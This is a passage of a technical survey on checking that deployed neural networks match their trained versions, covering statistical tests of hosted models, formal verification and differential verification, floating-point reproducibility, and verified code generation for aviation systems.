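A customer who sees only the text cannot simply compare answers, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers instead, one from the published weights and one from the host. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character, and calculate:

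distance = average match within the reference answers + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two collections

If all three averages are 6, the distance is zero. If the reference answers still match each other in 6 places on average, but the host's answers match each other in 9 and match the reference answers in only 5, the distance is 6 + 9 − (2 × 5) = 5. To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, the researchers work out how large it gets when both collections come from the same model.

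In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as quantisation with a median probability of 77.4%. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 services running Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a completely different model's answers would have.

Later studies found the method less dependable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantisation of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, and that two genuine installations of the same model could look quite different. *CertClaim* (2026) makes a similar criticism of several newer tests. They compare a service with a single reference configuration, so they report a change of model when an honest host has only changed its settings.

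Differences between hosts of the same model are common. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 hosted models for one-word answers, such as a random number or colour, and used the distribution of answers as a fingerprint. He compared 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model, and ten pairs were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner stresses that updated weights, permitted quantisation or caching could explain such gaps. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) used random numbers and strings in a similar way and flagged 14 of 15 same-model pairs as different, which they attribute to real differences in quantisation and low-level code.

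*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate such differences from fraud, in which a host secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce. The method first corrects for the overall shift, then counts the answers that are still highly improbable. On 26 apparently honest services, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 test settings, 200 requests gave it at least a 69% chance of detecting that a host had replaced 10% of the answers. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, never detected the replacement under the same allowance for honest variation.

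*API-TAIL* is designed to tolerate changes of settings, including some that an engineer would want to know about. This makes it better at detecting fraud but a poor substitute for back-to-back testing, because a host that runs the right weights with an unsuitable setting may pass.

### Replaying the same random choices

Anyone who has the weights can make a more exact comparison, but comparing whole answers reveals little about whether the models differ. Language models can be hard to reproduce even without deliberate randomness. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most probable token. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer may change too.

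Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this by feeding the host's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and asking at each position which token the copy would have chosen next. Both sides use the same seed, the starting value for the random-number generator, so the random part of the choice is identical too. Each possible token gets a score:

score = the model's score for the token + temperature × random number

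Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and the model chooses the token with the highest score. Suppose the trusted copy gives "runway" a score of 5.31 and "road" a score of 5.30. If the host chose "road", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it chose a token with a score of 3.10, the gap is 2.21, and a few gaps that large suggest a fault.

With honest hosts, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers set the tolerance by measuring the gaps on several kinds of processor and serving software. Token-DiFR then distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took thousands. A customer without access to the seed can still test at temperature zero, where sampling isn't random, but a dishonest host could run the proper model only for those requests. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and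 colleagues (2026) propose that hosts supply cryptographic evidence of correct computation for a small share of requests. This reduced throughput by less than 1%.

Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide which implementations counted as honest. For one of their three models, a standard Hugging Face implementation differed from the reference about as much as a version in which they had deliberately quantised part of the model's working memory. They left the Hugging Face implementation out of the honest group in their main analysis, and noted that users must decide whether a difference of that size is acceptable.

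## Can mathematical proof rule out unintended behaviour?

Back-to-back testing doesn't show what happens on untested inputs. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, even if the region contains far more inputs than a computer could test. Tools called verifiers search for such proofs automatically. An engineer gives the verifier a network and a precise statement about it, and the verifier tries either to prove the statement or to find a counterexample, an input for which it is false.

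The statement can be a property of a single model. If f is the model and X is a region of inputs, a property has this form:

for every x in X: f(x) satisfies condition Q

For the smoke network, X could be all pairs of readings between 0 and 0.4, and Q could be "the output is below 1", so that the system gives no warning. The statement can also say that two models are equivalent. With f as the trained model and g as the deployed one, it becomes:

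for every x in X: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest difference the engineers will accept. For a classifier, they may only require that both models choose the same label.

A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true statement. Soundness matters more for a safety argument because an unsound verifier can report a dangerous network as safe, while an incomplete one sometimes gives no answer.

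### Proving a property by hand

This network has two nodes and measures how far an aircraft's two smoke detectors disagree:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, y − x)

output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when both readings lie between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity in turn:

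| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x − y | −1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 1 |
| y − x | −1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 2 |

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1 and y is 0, and h₂ only when x is 0 and y is 1, so they can't both reach 1 at once. The calculation misses this because it doesn't account for both nodes depending on the same two readings. In a deep network, the bounds get looser with each layer.

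Better methods bound each node with a formula in place of two fixed numbers. When a sum s lies between −1 and 1, max(0, s) is never more than 0.5s + 0.5. Therefore:

h₁ ≤ 0.5(x − y) + 0.5

h₂ ≤ 0.5(y − x) + 0.5

Adding the two lines cancels x and y and leaves output ≤ 1, which proves the property. In larger networks, these formulas also give somewhat loose bounds, so the proof may still fail.

A verifier can then use *branch and bound*, which means splitting the region and bounding each part separately. If it cuts both ranges at 0.5, even plain intervals are enough:

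| x | y | h₁ at most | h₂ at most | Output at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If one part had failed, the verifier would have split it again. An image has thousands of input values, too many to split this way, so verifiers often split on the nodes instead. They treat a node's sum as positive in one branch and negative in the other.

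*Constraint solving* starts from the opposite assumption. The verifier writes the whole network as equations, adds the condition "output > 1", and asks a general-purpose solver for readings that satisfy everything. Each node gives two cases: either its sum is at least zero and passes through unchanged, or the sum is negative and becomes zero. Two nodes give four combinations:

- If both sums are at least zero, x equals y and the output is 0.
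- If only x − y is at least zero, the output is x − y, which is at most 1.
- If only y − x is at least zero, the output is y − x, which is also at most 1.
- The sums cannot both be negative.

No combination allows an output above 1, so the property holds. A network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but a good solver uses contradictions to rule out many of them at once. After finding that two nodes cannot both have negative sums, it skips every combination in which they do. The problem is still NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

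### From collision avoidance to larger networks

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that the oldest test for verifiers comes from aviation. It uses 45 small networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the system wrote properties it should satisfy. One is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict".

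Early attempts to check these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the latest annual competition, three tools each settled all 186 cases under a limit of 116 seconds per case (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The property held in 139 cases, and the tools found counterexamples in the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of the proofs.

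Collins Aerospace supplied another set of networks, which predict the remaining life of an aircraft component. The company presents this kind of checking as a crucial step towards showing that a trained model has no unintended functions. One property requires predictions to move in the right direction when the measurements change in a certain way. Seven tools settled all 62 cases and found counterexamples in 17 cases.

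The winner's results on these and some larger networks were as follows:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Component life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | about 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
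| Image classifiers, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Whether a proof succeeds evidently depends on more than the network's size. The tool proved every property it was given for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the cases unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Much also depends on the region of inputs and the operations in the network. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel vary, and transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, s).

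The way engineers write a network also affects how hard it is to prove its properties. One benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks into equivalent ones for which the same property is harder to prove. An optimiser that preserves a network's function could presumably make a proof harder by accident.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

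A verification tool's mistakes are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, far more than the winner. But that benchmark leaves out most cases with counterexamples, so a tool could report false proofs without anyone noticing. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so some of its 200 proofs may be false. Other benchmarks address this by using networks whose answers are known in advance, such as networks that encode logic puzzles with known solutions.

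A stronger remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof in full, so that a small separate program can check each step. Engineers then need to trust only the checker, which is much simpler than the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a checker that uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. The competition's organisers would eventually like to require such proofs.

### Proving that two models agree

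For checking the implementation, a proof that compares the trained and deployed models is more useful. Bounding each model's output separately and subtracting the bounds usually gives only a loose bound on the difference.

Suppose a conversion tool has changed a weight in the two-node network, so that its first node calculates max(0, x − 0.9y). For readings between 0 and 1, the original and converted networks both give outputs between 0 and 1. From these ranges alone, we can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 1.

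*Differential verification* instead tracks the difference between the two networks through the layers. The first node's sum has changed by 0.1y, which is between 0 and 0.1. Taking max(0, s) never enlarges a difference, and the second node has not changed, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1. This bound cannot be improved, because when both readings are 1, the original network outputs 0 and the converted one outputs 0.1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the advantage with a simpler case, two networks that compute the same thing. The difference starts at zero and stays at zero in every layer, which proves that the networks are equivalent, while bounds computed separately for each network get looser from layer to layer.

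An equivalence proof also lets engineers use properties proved for the trained model to establish bounds for the deployed one. If the trained network's output never exceeds 1 and the two networks' outputs always differ by at most 0.1, the deployed network's output never exceeds 1.1. Engineers who leave enough margin in their original proofs do not have to repeat them for the deployed model.

*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) applies this approach to quantisation. The tool first bounds the difference between the original and quantised networks, working layer by layer. If the bound is too loose, it writes both networks as constraints and passes them to a solver. It covers networks that quantise both the weights and the values passed between layers, and it accounts for values cut off because they fall outside the available range.

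In one worked example, the largest error over nine neighbouring inputs was 0.067 when both the weights and the values between layers were quantised, and 0.044 when only the weights were. An analysis that ignored the values between layers would therefore have underestimated the error by about a third. The main experiments used ACAS Xu networks and networks for handwritten digits, with 310 to 4,890 nodes and 4 to 10 bits per number. Following the difference proved many more cases than subtracting separate bounds, and the solver then settled many of the rest.

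Other tools try to reduce the computation or offer a weaker guarantee. *MUC-G4* (2025) keeps the contradictions that a solver found while checking the original network and uses them to narrow the search when checking the compressed one. *SimCert* (2026) issues a probabilistic certificate of similarity instead of a guarantee for every input.

Two classifiers usually cannot be proved to choose the same label throughout a region that includes a tie between the top two scores, because a tiny deviation near the tie can change the label. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proposes requiring agreement only where a network is sufficiently confident, which makes it possible to prove statements about large regions, not just small neighbourhoods of chosen images. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions, the median speed of the paper's tool was more than 300 times that of α,β-CROWN.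 But tracking the difference between the two networks slowed down proofs of the stricter requirement that labels be identical everywhere.

Until recently, the standard language for specifying verification tasks could describe only one network at a time. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) present a version that can describe several. One use they mention is checking whether a quantised network is equivalent to the original. An engineer can declare that two networks have the same structure but different weights, which lets the verifier reuse deductions about one for the other.

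The 2026 competition included 50 tasks that, judging by their names, compare ACAS Xu networks in this way. The winner proved 46 and refuted the other 4, under time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per task. This is encouraging for small control networks, but nobody has yet shown a comparably strong equivalence proof, over a useful range of images, for a network that finds runways in camera images.

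### The network on paper and the program that runs

All these proofs are about a mathematical description of a network, which may differ from the program on the aircraft. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the "implementation gap". They write that most verification papers implicitly assume that a proof about the ONNX version of a network also applies to its original implementation. But the conversion to ONNX is largely unverified, and the format does not define its operations precisely. Its documentation for convolution, the main operation in image networks, describes the calculation in one sentence, without a formula. A working group formed in 2024 is writing exact definitions for a subset of ONNX intended for safety-related systems, but as of May 2026 it had no release date.

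ONNX also does not specify the order of additions or the algorithm for each operation, and libraries round functions such as exponentials differently. A proof that uses exact real numbers does not account for these differences.

The competition's organisers met the same problem when they checked counterexamples. An input may narrowly violate a property in a verifier's own arithmetic but not when a standard program runs the network. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another presented an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as right. For 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample on one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but does not settle borderline cases, because another implementation might give a different answer.

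Szász and colleagues turned the gap into a formal result. They wrote the statement that engineers actually need roughly as follows, where E is the environment in which the program runs, including its number format and order of operations:

for every x in X that the machine can represent, and every output z that the program can produce for x in E: z satisfies Q

When parallel hardware can produce several outputs from the same input, the statement being proved has to hold for all of them. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier that is sound for exact arithmetic can still be unsound for this statement.

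A verifier's result may not hold for a program that adds the same numbers in a different order. For example, the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in single precision depends on the order of addition. A verifier that adds the 1 last makes no rounding errors and returns exactly 1, which is correct for exact arithmetic, but a program that first adds 1 to 2²⁴ returns 0. If the verifier had used the program's order, rounding its lower bound down and its upper bound up, it would have returned a range from 0 to 2, which includes both results.

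No simple rule for choosing the verifier's order solves the problem. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier that sorts the numbers from largest to smallest can still miss a possible output, and they suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is computationally hard in general. They also tested eight well-known verifiers and could make every one give a wrong result about how a deployed network would behave.

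In that test the networks were built to deceive. Engineers who train their own network and use ordinary tools face a milder risk, because rounding usually changes scores by less than a millionth. If a proof shows that an output stays at least 0.01 below its limit, a change that small would not push it over. But the size of the rounding error has been measured rather than proven, so the overall argument rests partly on testing. The argument also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, which is harder to justify for one downloaded from a public website.

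### Making the proof apply to the program

Engineers can close the gap by avoiding floating-point numbers. Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.01. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided that no total overflows. Rounding then happens only at known places, such as after a multiplication, and engineers can calculate its largest possible effect. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to get proofs that hold for the deployed program. However, engineers have to quantise the network and accept some loss of precision. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that whole-number networks need different verification methods from those in the mainstream tools.

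A verifier can also model the target environment exactly. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are sound for the deployed program if the environment always performs operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order, with the same precision and rounding. This condition is hard to meet for an online service that runs on several kinds of processor. It is easier to meet for an aviation team, which can choose a single processor and keep its software fixed. But the team would need to know the details of every library it uses, and a software update could invalidate the proof.

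VNN-LIB 2.0 helps a little with both approaches because engineers now have to declare which type of number a network uses. This makes it clear whether a verifier's proof applies to exact numbers or 32-bit ones. However, the declaration does not specify the order of operations.

In principle, engineers could use verifiers for ordinary software to prove properties of the low-level code directly. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the size and complexity of neural-network code still limit these tools. A compiler proved correct would be another way to connect proofs about the model to the low-level code.

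Even a perfect proof about the network's code covers only what happens after numbers enter the network. If the code that prepares the smoke network's inputs doesn't convert percentages to fractions, a proof for readings between 0 and 1 remains true but no longer covers what the network receives. Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between real-world quantities and the numbers that represent them the "embedding gap". They want future tools to let engineers state a property of the whole system, such as "no warning when smoke is below 40%", and to translate it automatically into a statement about the network.

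### Properties that nobody thought to state

A proof of a property rules out only the behaviour that the property forbids. For the original three-node smoke network, a verifier could prove that the system gives no warning when both readings are between 0 and 0.4. This proof would succeed even though the network gives a false alarm for some negative readings, because the property does not cover them. A verifier will find that fault almost at once, but only if someone extends the region to include negative readings.

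Negative readings are fairly easy to think of, but nobody can write a complete set of properties for images of runways. Researchers therefore usually prove that a network's answer stays the same when a known image changes slightly. In the transformer benchmark, each of an image's 3,072 values could go down one brightness step, stay the same or go up one. That allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different images, far too many to test one by one, but they would all look the same to a person. A network that recognises bears by the snow could pass such a check on every photograph in its test set, because none of the altered images replaces the snow with grass.

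Equivalence proofs partly avoid this limit, because the trained model itself serves as the specification. Engineers don't have to predict that a compiler might put eight values in the wrong order or that quantisation might cut off a large one. If either fault changes the output by more than ε anywhere in the region, a sound verifier cannot report the models as equivalent. The engineers still have to choose a region that includes the unusual conditions in which the models might differ, and the proof has to describe the program that actually runs. An equivalent model also keeps whatever the original learned in training, so a deployed smoke network that is provably identical to the trained one will give the same false alarm at −2 and −0.5.

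## Can the deployed program be built so that it is easier to check?

Proofs and comparison tests are harder when a chain of tools has rearranged a model's calculations in undocumented ways. Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by restricting what the tools may do. They first describe the trained model so precisely that any two programs that implement it correctly must give the same or nearly the same outputs. They then generate plain code from that description with tools they have reason to trust. This can prevent many implementation faults and make the remaining ones easier to detect.

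### What a model file leaves open

ONNX's one-sentence definition of convolution shows why a precise description matters. A convolution slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the input. At each position, the program multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Suppose the input is 1, 2, 3 and the filter is 1, 0, −1. Machine-learning frameworks calculate:

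1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 3 × (−1) = −2

In mathematics, however, a convolution reverses the filter first:

1 × (−1) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 2

ONNX's documentation page *Conv* does not specify whether the filter should be reversed. The filters in all its worked examples contain only ones, so a program that reversed the filter would still reproduce every example. Few programmers would make this mistake, because they already know the convention is not to reverse it.

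The documentation's wording has also changed. Programs often add zeros at the edges of the input, and the original text for one automatic setting called for enough zeros to make the output as large as the input. Taken literally, for an input of five values and a three-value filter that moves two places at a time, this means adding six zeros to get five outputs. Since version 11, the documentation has instead given a formula, which leads to two zeros and three outputs.

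*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) also notes that ONNX does not define what an operation should return when the result is outside the range of its number format. For example, ONNX's whole-number convolution, *ConvInteger*, allows the total to overflow 32 bits. On one processor the total might then wrap round to a large negative number, while on another it might stop at the largest number that fits.

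Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The ONNX specification does not prescribe how to run a model, so hardware makers can choose the fastest way. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the documentation for some operators refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. The definitions also keep changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) counts 217 updates to operators across 18 versions of the operator set.

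### How precise does the description need to be?

Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, distinguish four levels of precision. Each level adds to the one before:

| Level | What the description specifies | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | A mathematical formula for each operation | Number formats |
| SL1 | Number formats, and what happens outside their range | Order of operations |
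| SL2 | The order of every addition and multiplication, and how to approximate functions such as exponentials | How the hardware carries them out |
| SL3 | Which registers and instructions the program uses, and how it rounds | Nothing: every bit of the output matches |

They place ONNX roughly at the first level. The last level matters because many processors can multiply and add in a single instruction, rounding only once. Suppose two programs calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 with the same operations in the same order, on a machine that keeps three significant digits. The program that uses separate instructions rounds the product to 5.61 and gets 0.01, while the one that uses the combined instruction keeps the exact product and gets 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088.

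Matching the training framework bit for bit would mean reverse-engineering it, which Valot and colleagues consider very costly, and the work would apply to only one version of the framework. They propose to calculate how much the deployed model may deviate. One of their models estimates an aircraft's weight. Its largest error on 4,288 test cases was 0.55, and the designers allowed up to 1.0. For any input:

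deployed model's error ≤ trained model's error + difference between the two models

A difference of up to 0.44 is therefore acceptable on those cases. The researchers made similar calculations for seven other measures of quality, and the strictest allowed a difference of 0.008. The C program on an embedded processor differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007, more than 10,000 times smaller than that strictest limit. A version with 16-bit whole numbers also passed, but a 12-bit version differed by up to 0.02 and failed.

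This gives testers a tolerance that they can justify from the system's requirements. However, the differences come from a finite set of test cases. Valot and colleagues do not prove that the deployed model always stays within the tolerance, and they leave that proof for future work.

### A safety profile with machine-checked operators

The SONNX ("Safe ONNX") working group is writing stricter definitions for ONNX. Its members include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the Portuguese company Critical Software. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn describes the goal as a profile that meets industrial and safety needs without diverging from the standard. A profile is a subset with stricter rules, so ordinary ONNX tools should still be able to read the files. An earlier attempt, *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), extended a different exchange format, NNEF, so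 that a model's description also specifies how a program should execute it.

Some SONNX members are also producing code with machine-checked proofs. In the software published with *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, each operator starts with a description in words, formulas and examples. The researchers turn this into two formal specifications in Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. The abstract specification states the mathematics. For adding two tables of numbers, it amounts to:

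c[i, j] = a[i, j] + b[i, j]

The concrete specification is a program that works on computer memory, where a table is stored as one long list of numbers. If the table has n columns, the number in row i and column j is at position i × n + j, counting from zero. The researchers prove that this program always returns what the abstract specification requires, then extract C code from it. Such a proof would rule out mistakes like the one in ONNX-MLIR, which put eight values in the wrong order.

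So far, the method covers very small models. The only complete network in the published software is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes a second paper that extends the proofs from single operators to graphs of connected ones. The company suggests using the verified code as a trusted reference for testing optimised programs. This may be the code's most practical use in the near future, because a reference that runs only in the laboratory does not need to be fast.

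*TorchLean* (2026) describes a similar project in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The project uses one definition of a network for specification, execution and verification. But it treats the fast arithmetic routines as external components, so a fault in one of them could still change the output.

### Generating plain C code

Engineers who cannot yet get proofs for a whole network can at least generate code that is easy to follow. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that produces C code from a trained network in which data flows only from input to output. The tool has a template for each kind of layer. It fills in the templates and writes the layers one after another into a single function, with memory for the results reserved in advance.

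The resulting loops resemble those in the smoke-detector program, so a reviewer can match each layer to its code and see the order of the additions. An ordinary C compiler keeps that order unless developers select an option that permits reordering. Valot and colleagues, who used ACETONE and two other code generators, switched off all compiler optimisation.

Engineers can also calculate the worst-case execution time of such code, which is the longest it could take to run. A fast average is not enough for a flight computer, because it has to produce its answers before a deadline. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper limit of 29 billion processor cycles per image for a network modelled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. That is 29 seconds at a billion cycles a second. Two convolution layers accounted for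 83% of the total.

That limit applies to a simple processor, because the timing tool did not support the more modern one used in the experiments. The middle part of the network took 272 million cycles on the modern processor, whereas the calculated limit for that part was 4.8 billion. Even so, a system that has to process ten images a second would probably need a smaller network or faster code.

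Spreading the work over four processor cores reduced the total time by only 8%, because the two slow convolutions come before the network splits into parallel branches and every core ran them in full. In the part with branches, the measured gain was 31%. Each copy of a layer runs entirely on one core, and the cores exchange results at fixed points, so the order of additions does not depend on which core finishes first. But the limited memory of such boards still restricts the size of the network, and running copies of a layer on several cores uses more memory.

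Whole-number arithmetic can save far more time on simple hardware. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports a worst-case time of about 0.75 seconds in fixed point and 30 seconds in floating point for one network on a 50 MHz processor.

Simple generators also support fewer kinds of model. Valot and colleagues' weight estimator uses LSTM layers, which process a series of measurements over time, and none of the generators they considered could handle these layers. They rebuilt the model by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated the C code from that version. They also had to adjust the exported ONNX files to suit the generators. Someone has to check each adjustment, so a simpler generator can mean more manual work elsewhere.

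### Proving a compiler's rules once

A C compiler still has to translate the code ACETONE generates. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that every program it compiles keeps the meaning of its source code, including the floating-point arithmetic. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, say the drawbacks are that the proof takes effort and a separate set of tools is needed. A team could compile ACETONE's output with CompCert and then concentrate on checking ACETONE.

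The large model compilers have no such proof, but researchers can prove parts of them correct. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied 175 rules that Google's XLA compiler uses to simplify a model's graph. XLA's developers rely on tests to check these rules, and sometimes restrict a rule because they are unsure whether a more general version would be correct.

One rule concerns zeros that a program adds to the input of a convolution. XLA's convolution can insert zeros between the values (dilation) and then add zeros at the ends (padding). If a separate operation has already added padding, the compiler can save a step by letting the convolution add it instead. Suppose the input is 3, 5, the separate operation adds one zero at the front, and the convolution then puts one zero between neighbouring values:

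3, 5 → 0, 3, 5 → 0, 0, 3, 0, 5

If the compiler simply moved the single zero of padding into the convolution, the result would be one zero short:

3, 5 → 3, 0, 5 → 0, 3, 0, 5

The convolution has to add two zeros at the front. The general formula is:

new padding = convolution's own padding + dilation × separate padding

Here the dilation is 2, because neighbouring values end up two places apart, so the new padding is 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. XLA's developers applied the rule only when neither operation inserted zeros between values. Of the harder case, they wrote in a comment, "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved a general version that also covers zeros the separate operation inserts between values.

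Arora and colleagues give another rule to show why testing a few shapes of input is not enough. On one side of the rule, the program keeps the first half of the input. On the other, it keeps every second value. Both then set part of the result to zero. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, both sides return 1, 0. For a table of the numbers 1 to 16 in four rows of four, they return different results:

| | First row | Second row |
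|---|---|---|
| Keep the first half | 1, 2 | 5, 0 |
| Keep every second value | 1, 3 | 9, 0 |

A developer who tested this rule only on lists would never see it fail. For each rule, TensorRight calculates a number of dimensions such that, if the rule holds up to that number, it holds for any number of dimensions. It then uses a solver to check those cases for inputs of every size. It proved 115 of the 175 rules, 108 of them in under a second each.

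### What "correct" means for a rewrite rule

TensorRight's proofs use real numbers, not floating-point ones. This hardly matters for the padding rule, since both versions pass the same values to the convolution in the same order. It matters more for rules that regroup a sum, for example by adding up parts of a list separately and then combining the totals. Such a rule is correct for real numbers but can change the program's output, as with the sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴.

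Rules can also fail for special values. Replacing x − x with 0 is correct for real numbers, but in floating-point arithmetic, infinity minus infinity is NaN. The rule would turn this invalid result into an ordinary zero and hide it from any later check. Engineers must therefore decide whether "correct" means equal in real arithmetic, equal in every bit, or equal within a stated error.

TensorRight also cannot express rules that depend on how memory stores the values, such as reshaping a table. XLA's simplifier has 29 such rules, and mistakes in the order of values can badly change a model's output. Arora and colleagues had to rewrite the rules in TensorRight's language, so XLA's code for a proved rule may still contain a bug.

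### Checking each compilation

Translation validation checks an individual compilation without proving the compiler correct in general. A checker takes the program before and after compilation, expresses both versions as formulas, and uses a solver to search for an input on which their results differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, that compilation was correct, even if the compiler has bugs that affect other programs.

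The result of the check depends on which arithmetic the formulas use. In the earlier example, a compiler replaced (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. A checker that uses real numbers would accept this change, but one that models a machine with three significant digits would reject it, because the two expressions give different results when x is 97.6.

Yang and colleagues mention two such checkers, Alive2 for the LLVM compiler framework and MLIR-TV for MLIR, the framework beneath many model compilers. MLIR-TV simplifies floating-point arithmetic so that the solver can finish in a reasonable time. This simplification allows results that the real program cannot produce, so the checker may fail to confirm a correct compilation.

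For aviation, checking each compilation has a practical advantage over proving the compiler correct, because a team can keep its existing compiler and needs a successful check only for the program it will install. The checker must be able to read the compiler's input and output. If a check fails, the team can switch off the optimisation responsible and compile again. An online service that often recompiles its models for several kinds of processor would have to repeat the check each time.

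### Making every bit match

On parallel hardware, engineers can also make results reproducible by fixing the order of additions. Otherwise, the answer to one request may depend on how many other requests the server is handling at the same time. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests altered one language model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

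A fixed order does not have to be slow. To add eight numbers, a processor can always use this order:

((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

The four inner additions can run at the same time, so the sum takes three steps instead of the seven it would take from left to right. For 1,024 numbers, it takes 10 steps instead of 1,023. Yang and colleagues built this order into Triton, a compiler for graphics-processor routines, and also collected figures for other methods:

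| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Exact sums, using very wide numbers or splitting the inputs into small integers | Several times the work |
| Intel's mathematics library, restricted to one set of instructions | Can more than halve the speed |
| Earlier rewritten graphics-processor routines | About 20% of matrix-multiplication speed |
| Balanced order in Triton | Within 10% of unrestricted speed for 19 of 27 routines, and faster for 5 |

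Bit-for-bit reproducibility is possible even for very large models. According to Yang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved it in the training system for its V4 model, regardless of how many examples the system processes together. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library with its own and switched off compiler options that allow less exact arithmetic. The system is far larger than any with machine-checked inference code, but reproducible results can still be wrong.

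When two programs should give exactly the same output, testers don't need a tolerance, so they would catch even the smallest shift in a score on the first input that triggers it.

Yang and colleagues also built a tool that compares two compiled routines, without running them, to check whether they return the same bits for every input. It sometimes misses equivalent routines, but the researchers designed it never to accept two that differ. An automatic tuning tool can use it to search for the fastest version of a routine among those that give identical results.

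The checker reads assembly code, the last readable form before machine code. The hardware maker's software then translates the assembly code and may reorder additions that it classifies as safe to move. This translation sometimes happens when the program loads, so a driver update can change the results even though the program is the same.

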